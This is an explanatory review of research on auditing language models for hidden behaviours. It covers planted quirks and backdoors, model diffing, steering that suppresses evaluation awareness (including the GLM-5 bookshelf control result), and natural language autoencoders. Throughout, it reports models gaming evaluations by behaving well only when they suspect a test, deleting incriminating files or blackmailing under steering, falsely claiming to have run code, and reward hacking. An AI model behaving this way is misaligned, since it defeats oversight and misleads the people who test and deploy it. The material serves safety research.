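Although the text had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, δ still reflected the topic of the training, which suggests that the training had changed the model even where that topic didn't come up. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When Minder and colleagues converted its δ into words, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they used δ as a steering vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about "cozy cat coffee". Across the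 different kinds of planted model, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training.

They then gave this evidence to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the planted model and the original. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the planted models, and for 82% without sending any prompts. An agent with no access to δ identified the aim for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with δ scored highly on the finer details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without it. Scores were similar across model families, though modestly lower on Gemma 2 9B.

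Minder and colleagues think that this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by always giving cake-related text a higher probability. To test this, they reset the planted model's activations along δ to their values in the original model. Predictions of the training documents got worse, while predictions of ordinary text improved in the Qwen and Llama models they tried, as one would expect if the bias came from overfitting. The result for Gemma was unclear, because resetting its activations in any direction did some damage.

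Broad chat training, by contrast, left little or no trace of this kind, which is the main worry about realism. A tendency that emerged during a deployed model's post-training would have developed alongside thousands of other changes, and it might not affect the model's response to every web page. The subtraction also needs an earlier version of the same model, which an outside auditor may not have.

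Minder and colleagues made the training less narrow by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the planted documents. Even one part pretraining text to ten parts planted documents reduced the traces substantially. With equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. In the smallest Llama model, however, the false beliefs also became weaker, which may explain part of the reduction in traces.

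This may help explain why the transcript-trained models in AuditBench, which learned from a half-and-half mixture, were harder to audit than the document-trained ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested another white-box method on the same collection. The method isolates the dominant direction in which training changed a model's weights. It did much better than earlier methods on the document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on the transcript-trained ones.

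### What a detection rate measures

Comparing models with planted behaviours is unfair if some are easier test cases just because they show their behaviour more strongly. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of this difference in strength. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models with about a billion parameters each. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one until the models showed a given quirk at nearly the same rate.

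Detection still varied widely, and which training method made a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data was not a reliable remedy either. In eight comparisons with an activation oracle, mixing in an equal amount made detection clearly worse in two, clearly better in two, and about the same in four. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the model's original post-training data, usually produced some of the hardest models to read.

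Szablewski and colleagues also used the models with planted quirks as teachers, training a clean model from the other family on their answers. The students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers did. However, the activation oracle led to the right quirk being identified in only 16.3% of cases for the students, compared with 41.1% for models that had learned the quirk directly.

This difference changes the result of the earlier calculation, in which a deployed model had a 10% chance of a hidden property and the false-alarm rate was 5%. If the method transfers perfectly, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to 1.2% with a detection rate of 90%, but only to 6.4% with a rate of 41.1% and to 8.9% with a rate of 16.3%. A reviewer who had tested only the directly trained models would be too reassured by the absence of an alarm, and could not discover this from those models alone.

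Some planted models may also be too hard a test, because narrow training can damage a model. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that existing planted models follow instructions less well than their base models and have less coherent preferences. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reran audits on 19 of the models from the *Lottery* collection. The logit lens tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool might therefore do better on an undamaged deployed model than on a damaged stand-in.

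That evidence is only correlational, and it is mixed. Wang and colleagues also planted biases in models that answer medical questions. A relative of the logit lens revealed more about a racial bias in the models with better medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias in the models that had kept more of their chat ability.

A detection rate therefore depends on both the method and the way the behaviour was planted, and nobody knows which way of planting comes closest to how a deployed model would acquire a real fault. The usual rates could be too high or too low, although the results for students and for realistic training suggest that they are too high. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to naturally occurring ones.

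A method can be tested on hidden behaviours that open models already have. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, which learned from their developer's training to conceal facts they know about sensitive topics. Probes on the models' activations were about as good at detecting the lies as a language model that judged the answers, and they used less compute.

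Kane and colleagues used another Qwen model, which sometimes claims to have run code when it can't, much as Fable 5.1 did in Anthropic's transcripts. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found this behaviour, but no prompt that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on blatant examples of each behaviour while updating only 5% of the weights in a small add-on. The false claims about code reached 64% of the level they reached when the whole add-on was trained, and the other two behaviours stayed at zero. This is encouraging, but the ground truth is weaker than with a planted behaviour, because a failed search doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent.

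### Planted behaviours as a minimum test

Planted behaviours can still expose weak methods, even if they are unrealistically easy to detect. If a method misses them, there is little reason to trust it on harder cases. Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about planted models, provided that researchers make them more realistic and challenging.

Failure to find a planted behaviour seems to count against a method, provided the reviewer has confirmed that the behaviour is present and the model is otherwise in good order. A miss on a faint behaviour or a damaged model proves little. The behaviour must also be easy for the particular method to find. The traces in δ are obvious to someone who can subtract the original model's activations from the planted model's, but they may be much less useful to a verbalizer that reads only the planted model. In the *Lottery* experiments, tools generally did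 better when they could compare the two models.

Honesty steering, for example, lowered the agent's success rate in AuditBench from 35.5% to 22.3%, even though the models showed their behaviours and the agent could already find many of them by chatting. A developer basing a safety claim on the same setup would have to explain why it should do better on the deployed model.

Passing is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on which models the method passed on. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing on many versions of each behaviour, including students of other planted models, and giving little weight to any single result. A reviewer who follows this advice should publish the lowest detection rate along with the average. When a developer reports that a tool found nothing, the lowest rate is probably more relevant, because a fault that has survived the developer's other checks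 is unlikely to be easy to detect.

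## What happened when Anthropic's steering test was repeated on GLM-5?

Developers mostly want to know about behaviour that nobody planted. For example, a model might behave well in safety tests only because it recognises them. Anthropic studies this by steering the model to weaken its internal signs of suspicion, then checking whether it misbehaves more. In 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the procedure on Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5. A steering vector made from two sentences about a bookshelf changed GLM-5's behaviour about as much as one made from texts about being tested.

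### How Anthropic's test works

The test in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* starts with 100 honeypots, invented situations that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one of them, the model plays a company's assistant that has been sharing the company's techniques with students. A compliance scan will soon expose this, but during a maintenance window the model could delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of the 100 situations, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

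To weaken this suspicion, the researchers gave the model two short texts. One stated that the assistant was being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other that it was having a conversation with a user. They subtracted the activations on the last token of the second text from those on the last token of the first, which gave a vector pointing from "conversation" towards "test". Then they ran the honeypots again while pushing the activations the opposite way at every token, and counted the misaligned actions and the remarks about tests. They did the same with three other pairs of texts and with ten sparse autoencoder features that seemed relevant, such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream".

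Steering with each of these vectors made the remarks about tests less frequent. Some vectors also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of the honeypots. When the testing-versus-conversation vector was suppressed, the model in the maintenance-window story did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The effect depended heavily on the test. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

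Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It was also somewhat reassured that, even under the most effective vectors, the model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the same honeypots.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made the procedure more uniform. It built two vectors from contrasting system prompts used in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2025). It also kept two of its own contrasts, testing versus conversation and fiction versus reality. It took each vector from the residual stream at every layer and set the steering strength to about a tenth of the average activation size in the middle layer. Stronger steering began to produce garbled text.

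Only the testing-versus-conversation vector had much effect in Anthropic's automated audits, where another model leads Opus 4.6 through many different scenarios. It modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. Anthropic also ran three of its agentic misalignment tests, including one where the model could blackmail someone. Misaligned behaviour stayed near zero in all three with every vector.

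### What the control vectors are for

Anthropic uses control vectors because steering itself may disrupt the model, and it noticed a possible sign of this in the file-deletion example. The steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it in writing. Unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually do write out their reasoning, so steering may have degraded the model's reasoning.

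For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used ten randomly chosen autoencoder features as controls. They reduced the remarks about tests by less than the chosen vectors did and caused no misaligned actions. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic made the control vectors from pairs of similar sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These vectors also had much smaller effects in the audits than the testing-versus-conversation vector. Anthropic could therefore argue that the extra misbehaviour came from what that vector represents, since equally strong steering in unrelated directions didn't produce it.

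The comparison for Sonnet 4.5 has weaknesses that are visible without an open model. Anthropic gave the random features the same size as the chosen features, but it scaled the vectors made from pairs of texts separately and let their sizes vary. The random features are therefore a fair comparison for the chosen features, but not necessarily for the text-pair vectors. The sample of ten random features is also small. If a quarter of all random features caused misbehaviour, a sample of ten would contain none of them about 6% of the time.

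Control vectors also can't show that an evaluation vector represents only evaluation. Anthropic admits that its vectors might combine awareness of tests with something about ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing one would suppress both. It thinks this less likely because the contrasting texts don't mention good or bad conduct. But a text can carry such associations without mentioning them. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes steering a Qwen model towards an automated grader and away from a human one. A commenter guesses that Qwen's training had linked the word "human" with honesty and cooperation, so the model was steered away from those too.

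### The repeat on GLM-5

GLM-5 is a reasonable stand-in because models in its family do seem to recognise tests, and there would be little point in suppressing a model's suspicion of being tested if it had none. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the later GLM 5.1 scored 39% for evaluation awareness on a version of Anthropic's misalignment test.

The institute's Model Transparency Team published its results on the forum LessWrong. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of that post, the team followed the Opus 4.6 procedure, used the blackmail scenario, and steered at all layers at once. To check that steering hadn't broken the model, the team also ran MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

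Besides Anthropic's evaluation contrasts, the team tried many contrasts unrelated to testing or safety. In one pair, a woman placed a book on the bottom shelf in one version and the top shelf in the other. Smith gives no blackmail rates, but reports that the shelf vector affected blackmail about as much as the vector based on Hua and colleagues' prompts. Steering GLM-5 towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When the team steered towards the top shelf, the model didn't blackmail anyone and often wrote that it was in an evaluation.

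In the other results, stronger steering did not always have a larger effect, and increasing the strength sometimes reversed it. One vector made the model mention tests less often, but also made it less likely to misbehave in the runs where it didn't mention them. If suspicion of being tested were the only thing restraining the model, and the vector only reduced that suspicion, the model should have misbehaved more.

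According to Smith, the team believes that Anthropic's experiments probably do reveal real evaluation gaming, meaning that the models behave better because they recognise the test. But it thinks that more work is needed before anyone can be confident of this, and that people should treat safety claims based on steering with caution.

### Why a bookshelf might matter

Nobody has explained the shelf result, but one possible explanation is geometric. Suppose a model's residual stream held three numbers, and the last rose when the model represented its situation as a possible test. A shelf vector of (4, 3, 1) would point mostly in other directions, but adding twice this vector would still raise the last number by 2, and subtracting twice the vector would lower it by 2. Steering strongly with an almost unrelated vector can therefore also shift the model moderately in a relevant direction.

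This would explain why the two shelves had opposite effects. If steering had only damaged the model, one might expect similar damage in both directions. It would also explain why the capability checks are not enough, since a model can solve mathematics problems as well as before even though its suspicion or its willingness to blackmail has changed. The reversals at higher strengths don't fit this explanation, so it is probably incomplete.

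The example also suggests a reading that is fairly favourable to Anthropic. When GLM-5 was steered towards the top shelf, it often mentioned tests and didn't blackmail anyone. Perhaps the shelf vector worked by changing the model's suspicion, as an evaluation vector should. That would support the idea that suspicion restrains misbehaviour, but the shelf vector would still be a poor control, because a control vector is useful only if it doesn't affect the thing under study. Testers can't tell whether it does by reading the two sentences.

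### What follows for the results on Claude

The GLM-5 result is a counterexample to the general claim that a vector made from an unrelated contrast has little effect on a model's alignment. Anyone who uses such vectors as a neutral baseline now has to show that they are neutral in the model and test being used.

Anthropic measured its controls on Opus 4.6 and found small effects, and a result from another model can't overturn that measurement. The effects also appeared in different tests. In the blackmail scenario, the shelf vector made a large difference to GLM-5, but no vector raised Opus 4.6's blackmail rate much above zero. Anthropic's evidence of extra misbehaviour comes from its automated audits, and Smith describes no such audits of GLM-5.

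The repeat is also less relevant to Sonnet 4.5 than Smith suggests. Smith writes that it challenges the system cards of both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The shelf vector came from a pair of sentences, like the train vector for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's controls for Sonnet 4.5 were random autoencoder features. Random features may have the same problem, but the shelf vector result is not evidence that they do.

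Doubts about the controls mainly affect Anthropic's worrying conclusion that suspicion holds back some misbehaviour. If steering with unrelated vectors can also cause misbehaviour, the increase in misbehaviour during the audits is harder to attribute to reduced suspicion. The reassuring conclusion that the models behave fairly well even when less suspicious depends more on whether the steering removed their suspicion.

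Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.6 still suspected a test when steered in the blackmail scenario. It sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's answers and used an activation oracle to look for signs of suspicion. Steering had almost eliminated written remarks about tests and substantially reduced unwritten suspicion, but the oracle still detected a fairly high rate of it. The near-zero blackmail rate was therefore measured partly on a model that still suspected a test. If a vector can also make a model behave better for unrelated reasons, as one apparently did with GLM-5, a steered model might look safer than an unsuspecting one really is.

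### A test with a known answer

Hua and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by training evaluation awareness into a model themselves. They first trained it on documents which stated that it used Python type hints during evaluations but not in deployment, and that a particular cue always meant it was being tested. (Type hints are optional labels in code that show what kind of data to expect.) They then trained it further to reinforce the use of type hints in evaluation settings. The finished model wrote more type hints when it appeared to be in a test, so the researchers knew how it behaved when it did not suspect one.

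Steering made the model act as it did in deployment, even when the cue was present. Hua and colleagues built the vector from the original model, before this training, so it can't simply reflect the habit that training planted. This is good evidence that steering can suppress a model's response to a test, but weaker evidence about side effects, because a vector could restore the right number of type hints and still change the model's willingness to blackmail someone. A reviewer could learn more by trying the shelf vector on the same model. If that also removed the type hints, success on this test would be little evidence that a vector represents evaluation.

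Vectors from Hua and colleagues' prompts, which worked on the planted model, had little effect on Claude in the Opus 4.6 audits. Anthropic's own testing-versus-conversation contrast had the largest effect there. The general method may have carried over, but Anthropic could not tell from its success on one model which texts to use on another.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also used a model trained to behave differently in evaluations. It separated the direction for recognising an evaluation from the direction for choosing how to act. Steering along one version of the recognition direction made the model behave more as it would in a test, but its remarks about tests did not increase proportionally. Counting such remarks therefore doesn't reliably show whether steering has changed a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

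### The same intervention on different models

Even when steering changes a model's awareness of tests, the effect on behaviour can differ between models. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each model, they trained a probe to distinguish reasoning that mentioned a possible test from reasoning that only dealt with the task. They then used the probe's direction to edit the model's weights, which differs slightly from adding a vector to the activations.

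The edits changed awareness as intended in all three models. Abdelnabi and Salem then gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript, and counted how often each model called the software tool that would carry out the task. The table shows the results for prompts that named a real institution.

| Model | No steering | Steered to be less aware of tests | Steered to be more aware of tests |
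|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Reducing awareness doubled the rate of harmful actions in Qwen3 but lowered it somewhat in the other two models, even though all three come from the Qwen family and have the same number of parameters. A reviewer who tested only Qwen3 might conclude that suspicion of being tested restrains harmful behaviour. Testing only QwQ could lead to the opposite conclusion, perhaps because the model treats a test as having no real consequences.

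The probes' accuracy at detecting awareness did not predict how a model would react when a tester suppressed that awareness. Accuracy was between 92.7% and 95.4%, and it was almost identical for QwQ and Qwen3, which reacted in opposite ways.

Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in how often the models carried out harmful requests on their other two sets of prompts, including the standard benchmark HarmBench. They suggest that the language model judging the answers may have missed partial compliance. Their main experiments also don't include steering along an unrelated direction, so after the GLM-5 result, it is unclear how much of the difference between the models comes from test awareness and how much from side effects that vary between models.

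The most direct check of Anthropic's contrasts on another open model used Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* chose it as the most evaluation-aware open-weight model in a survey and tried nine steering strategies on it. Four copied contrasts from Anthropic's system cards, and only the contrast between fiction and reality transferred to Kimi-K2.5. Even that contrast changed the model's harmfulness along with its evaluation awareness, the kind of confound Anthropic had said it could not rule out in Sonnet 4.5.

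A new strategy, which the paper calls an eval-awareness nudge, could raise or lower Kimi's evaluation awareness, and it reduced harm at every strength. The paper suggests that this vector captures the tendency to mention tests rather than harmfulness itself. That may be right, but if harm falls whether awareness goes up or down, the change in awareness can't be the whole reason. An unrelated control vector might have a similar effect.

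Rewording the prompts used to build a steering vector may not make it more reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared seven ways of writing these prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Each had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied a great deal from case to case. The paper concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and that some behaviours may need more complicated interventions than adding a single direction.

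### Making the comparison stronger

AI developers would do better to use many more unrelated control vectors and use their effects to measure what steering can do by accident. Smith advises developers to rely less on these vectors because they are not neutral, but this seems to be the wrong lesson, since the UK team discovered the problem only by testing them.

With only a few control vectors, an evaluation vector could easily have the largest effect by chance. Anthropic states that it used several control vectors on Opus 4.6. Suppose it used five, along with the four evaluation vectors. If the meaning of the texts made no difference, an evaluation vector would still have the largest effect four times out of nine. The size of the gap also matters, and Anthropic reports that it was substantial, but with so few controls it is hard to know how large a gap could arise by chance.

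If the developer instead chose one evaluation vector in advance and compared it with 19 controls, that vector would have only a 1 in 20 chance of coming first by luck. The controls would need to be as large as the evaluation vector, and the developer should publish the result for each one, because an average could hide a single vector like the shelf vector. The developer should also run each control in both directions, because the choice of which direction counts as positive is arbitrary for a sentence about a train or a book. A tester who had steered GLM-5 only towards the top shelf would have seen no blackmail.

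## What have outside tests of natural language autoencoders shown?

A reviewer can make a steering vector from two sentences, but a natural language autoencoder requires training two language models. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Outside researchers have therefore mostly tested the versions that Anthropic released for open models in May 2026, or trained small ones the same way. Their results suggest that the autoencoders' descriptions contain a good deal of information about an activation, but that most of the individual claims in them are wrong or unsupported.

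### How the autoencoder learns

The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off at the layer that h came from, sees only z and produces a guess R(z). Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

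FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing h̄ every time, and 1 means its reconstruction is perfect. If guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

In early attempts the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because a language model has never seen an activation in place of a word. Anthropic therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. These summaries are guesses about the model's internal state, because Opus 4.5 saw only the text. The verbalizer first learned to produce the summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. After this stage the score is typically 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training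 raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting style helps keep the text readable.

### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of that model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the method's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched language. This led the researchers to search for training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they found some.

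The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned that word. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two reconstructed activations as a steering vector. This made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time.

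In another test, an AI agent had to discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Anthropic had trained that version to exploit flaws in the model that scores answers during training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, reports that when the agent couldn't see the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it.

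Evaluation awareness has no known right answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings moved in the expected direction. The readings rose when the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards awareness of tests, and tended to fall when prompts became more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the readings would move the same way if the activation recorded only that a prompt looked artificial, with no belief about being tested.

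In *Would this change your answer?*, older Claude models received a plain description of four behaviours that Anthropic had investigated with the autoencoder, including the Russian answers. For each behaviour, Anthropic's explanation was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The explanations may well be right, but the autoencoder may not have been needed to think of them.

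Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic found that the descriptions often include false details about the text, such as invented quotations. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names and details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than isolated ones. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming findings by other methods. They also checked whether the autoencoder's two halves were using a private code, by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

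### The released versions

*NLA Models*, a collection hosted by kitft, contains autoencoders for four open models. Like the main Claude versions, each reads a single layer about two thirds of the way through its model. About 95% of the training text for the Claude versions resembled pretraining data, whereas chat made up half of the data in the main training of the open ones. The model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* gives a reconstruction score of 0.752 on that mixture. Claude's verbalizers write about 500 tokens per activation, while outside researchers have usually limited the open ones to 150.

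Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested all four in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. One language model received only the description and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates. Another compared every claim in the description with the text.

| Open model | Layer | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
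|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Descriptions can be both very useful and very inaccurate. For example, one text gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was revealing someone's real name, but it gave the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

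A claim that the text doesn't support can still be true of the activation. For example, a model planning to write "rabbit" represents a word that isn't in the text yet. But this can't explain the invented names.

### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

Suppose a verbalizer describes every recipe as a text about dogs, and every text about dogs as a recipe. If the reconstructor learns the same swap, the reconstructions are as good as before. More generally, if the verbalizer applies any reversible rewriting f to each description z and the reconstructor undoes it, the loss stays the same, because R(f⁻¹(f(z))) = R(z). Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation and describing it. A phone number, for example, identifies a person without describing them.

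The starting summaries are supposed to prevent such swaps, so a group of outside researchers tried corrupting them. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and a fifth of its usual number of documents. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other from summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. In its summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude traced the craft to 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Once both autoencoders were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 judged each verbalizer's claims about 1,000 new texts.

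| Starting summaries | Reconstruction score before and after the main training | Plausible claims before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training also made the ordinary autoencoder less accurate.

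The false descriptions often stayed close to the theme and quoted the last word correctly, as Claude had done even when told to lie. In a side experiment, an autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which covered the last word, still scored 0.67. A few true elements may therefore account for much of the score. The false statements might also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn.

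Training removes some kinds of bad text. When the researchers added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every starting summary, it disappeared in fewer than 100 rounds of training. Because the sentence was always the same, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false sentence can help if it varies with the activation, in which case training does not select against it.

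*Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, an online post about Qwen 3.6-27B, found direct signs that false details can still carry a lot of information. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions had no support in the text. Yet replacing them with others of the same kind lowered the reconstruction score by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims does more damage than deleting false ones, but only on average.

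The Qwen2.5-7B result shows that a description can be false even when the reconstruction is good. Claude's autoencoders are trained with the same objective, so a good reconstruction score doesn't prove that their descriptions are true either.

### Do the descriptions show how a model reasoned?

Other outside researchers gave about 900 competition mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer immediately, so any working had to happen internally. The researchers applied the verbalizer just before the answer.

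The best descriptions were impressive but rare. In one case, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and the description included the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Many problems were too hard for the models (Gemma solved 15% and Llama 18%), but even on the 123 easiest, the descriptions seldom gave a coherent line of reasoning. They almost never plausibly explained a wrong answer.

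It is also hard to tell whether a verbalizer has found the model's reasoning or has worked out the problem and the answer and then made the reasoning up. To test this, the researchers chose 65 wrong answers where Gemma's description seemed to contain a mistake, corrected the description, and steered Gemma with the difference between the two versions. This fixed 11 answers. As with the bookshelf, an unrelated vector worked almost as well, with one from a randomly chosen other problem fixing 10.

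On the mathematics problems, Qwen's autoencoder also did worse at reconstruction than a constant guess, even though it scored 0.752 on its training mixture. Much of the error was a consistent offset, and correcting for it helped. Still, a reviewer should measure reconstruction on the kind of text that the safety claim is about.

Longer training may not solve the problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a similar mathematics test on Qwen3-8B. The descriptions mentioned plausible solution methods more often during the first 100 rounds of training, then less often, even though reconstruction kept improving. Mossing works at Anthropic and Bazzani was in its fellowship programme, so this was not an independent test.

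### Do they report what changed the answer?

Auditors often want to know whether something in the prompt caused a model's behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood tested this with the two smallest released versions. Each model answered opinion questions twice, once normally and once under some influence, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. An answer counted as swayed if it changed to the suggested option.

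Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words of the descriptions and scored it on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. On survey questions, the classifier could tell which answer the model gave (at least 0.98) and, where Sood could measure it, which way the influence pushed (at least 0.81). It could barely tell whether the influence had changed the answer (0.58 to 0.60). In the two cases Sood checked, the answer alone predicted this just as well.

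The activations sometimes contained information that the descriptions left out. When the influence was a statement about what most people chose, a probe on Qwen's activations scored 0.86, compared with 0.58 for the descriptions. The gap was much smaller for other influences. On another dataset, the descriptions scored 0.83 to 0.92, but that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, so the classifier may have learned the claims' wording.

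Sood suspects that training never rewards the verbalizer for reporting this link. Adding a true sentence about whether the influence had worked helped the reconstructor no more than adding a false one. This is some evidence for Sood's suspicion, but the reconstructor was probably trained on few such sentences and might not have learned to use them.

*Would this change your answer?* reached a similar result on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs a and b. An AI agent predicted whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Access to the natural language autoencoder did not improve its predictions on either Gemma or Qwen3-8B, and neither did access to sparse autoencoders or activation oracles. The autoencoder's descriptions usually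 mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which had no obvious interest in a negative result.

Most of the numbers in this field come from language models acting as judges, and Sood's experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about them. Sood added a unique word to every description of a swayed answer and asked a judge to pick that description from a pair. The judge could have scored 100% by noticing the word, but it was right only 43% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma.

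### Where the method did better

The test closest to Anthropic's findings about Fable 5.1 had a more encouraging result. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete, and kept the cases where it reliably invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". Transcripts without an invented result triggered a false alarm only about 1% of the time. But the detection rate varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare autoencoders. A reviewer who trained just one autoencoder could easily get a misleading result.

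They also found that Qwen3-8B could usually guess a writer's native language, age group or historical period better from the descriptions than from the text itself. The verbalizer apparently brought out knowledge that the model couldn't otherwise report. This test may not work on a deployed model, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at these guesses from the text alone.

Autoencoders also seem to keep working after moderate changes to the model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied four models from three families, including copies trained to conceal a secret word. Describing the difference between a copy's activations and the original's revealed the word for most copies. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged verbalizers to twelve such copies,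 and the descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions. That is probably enough for an auditor to find the word by reading descriptions from many positions, though narrow training of this kind tends to leave obvious traces.

These results make it more reasonable for Anthropic to use an autoencoder on a later snapshot of the same model. Moving between unrelated models is a bigger step, although *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* describes a Gemma verbalizer that explains features mapped from Qwen.

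### Rewarding accuracy

The post on Qwen 3.6-27B describes adding a training reward for truth, based on the share of names and numbers in a description that appeared in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, that share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while the reconstruction score barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. So the false details were not necessary for reconstruction. But more than half of the details still failed the check, which counted only exact matches, and the experiment covered one model.

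Bazzani and Mossing found that when they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. Using the reward only for a short final stage of 50 rounds made the verbalizer's claims more accurate with a much smaller increase in vagueness.

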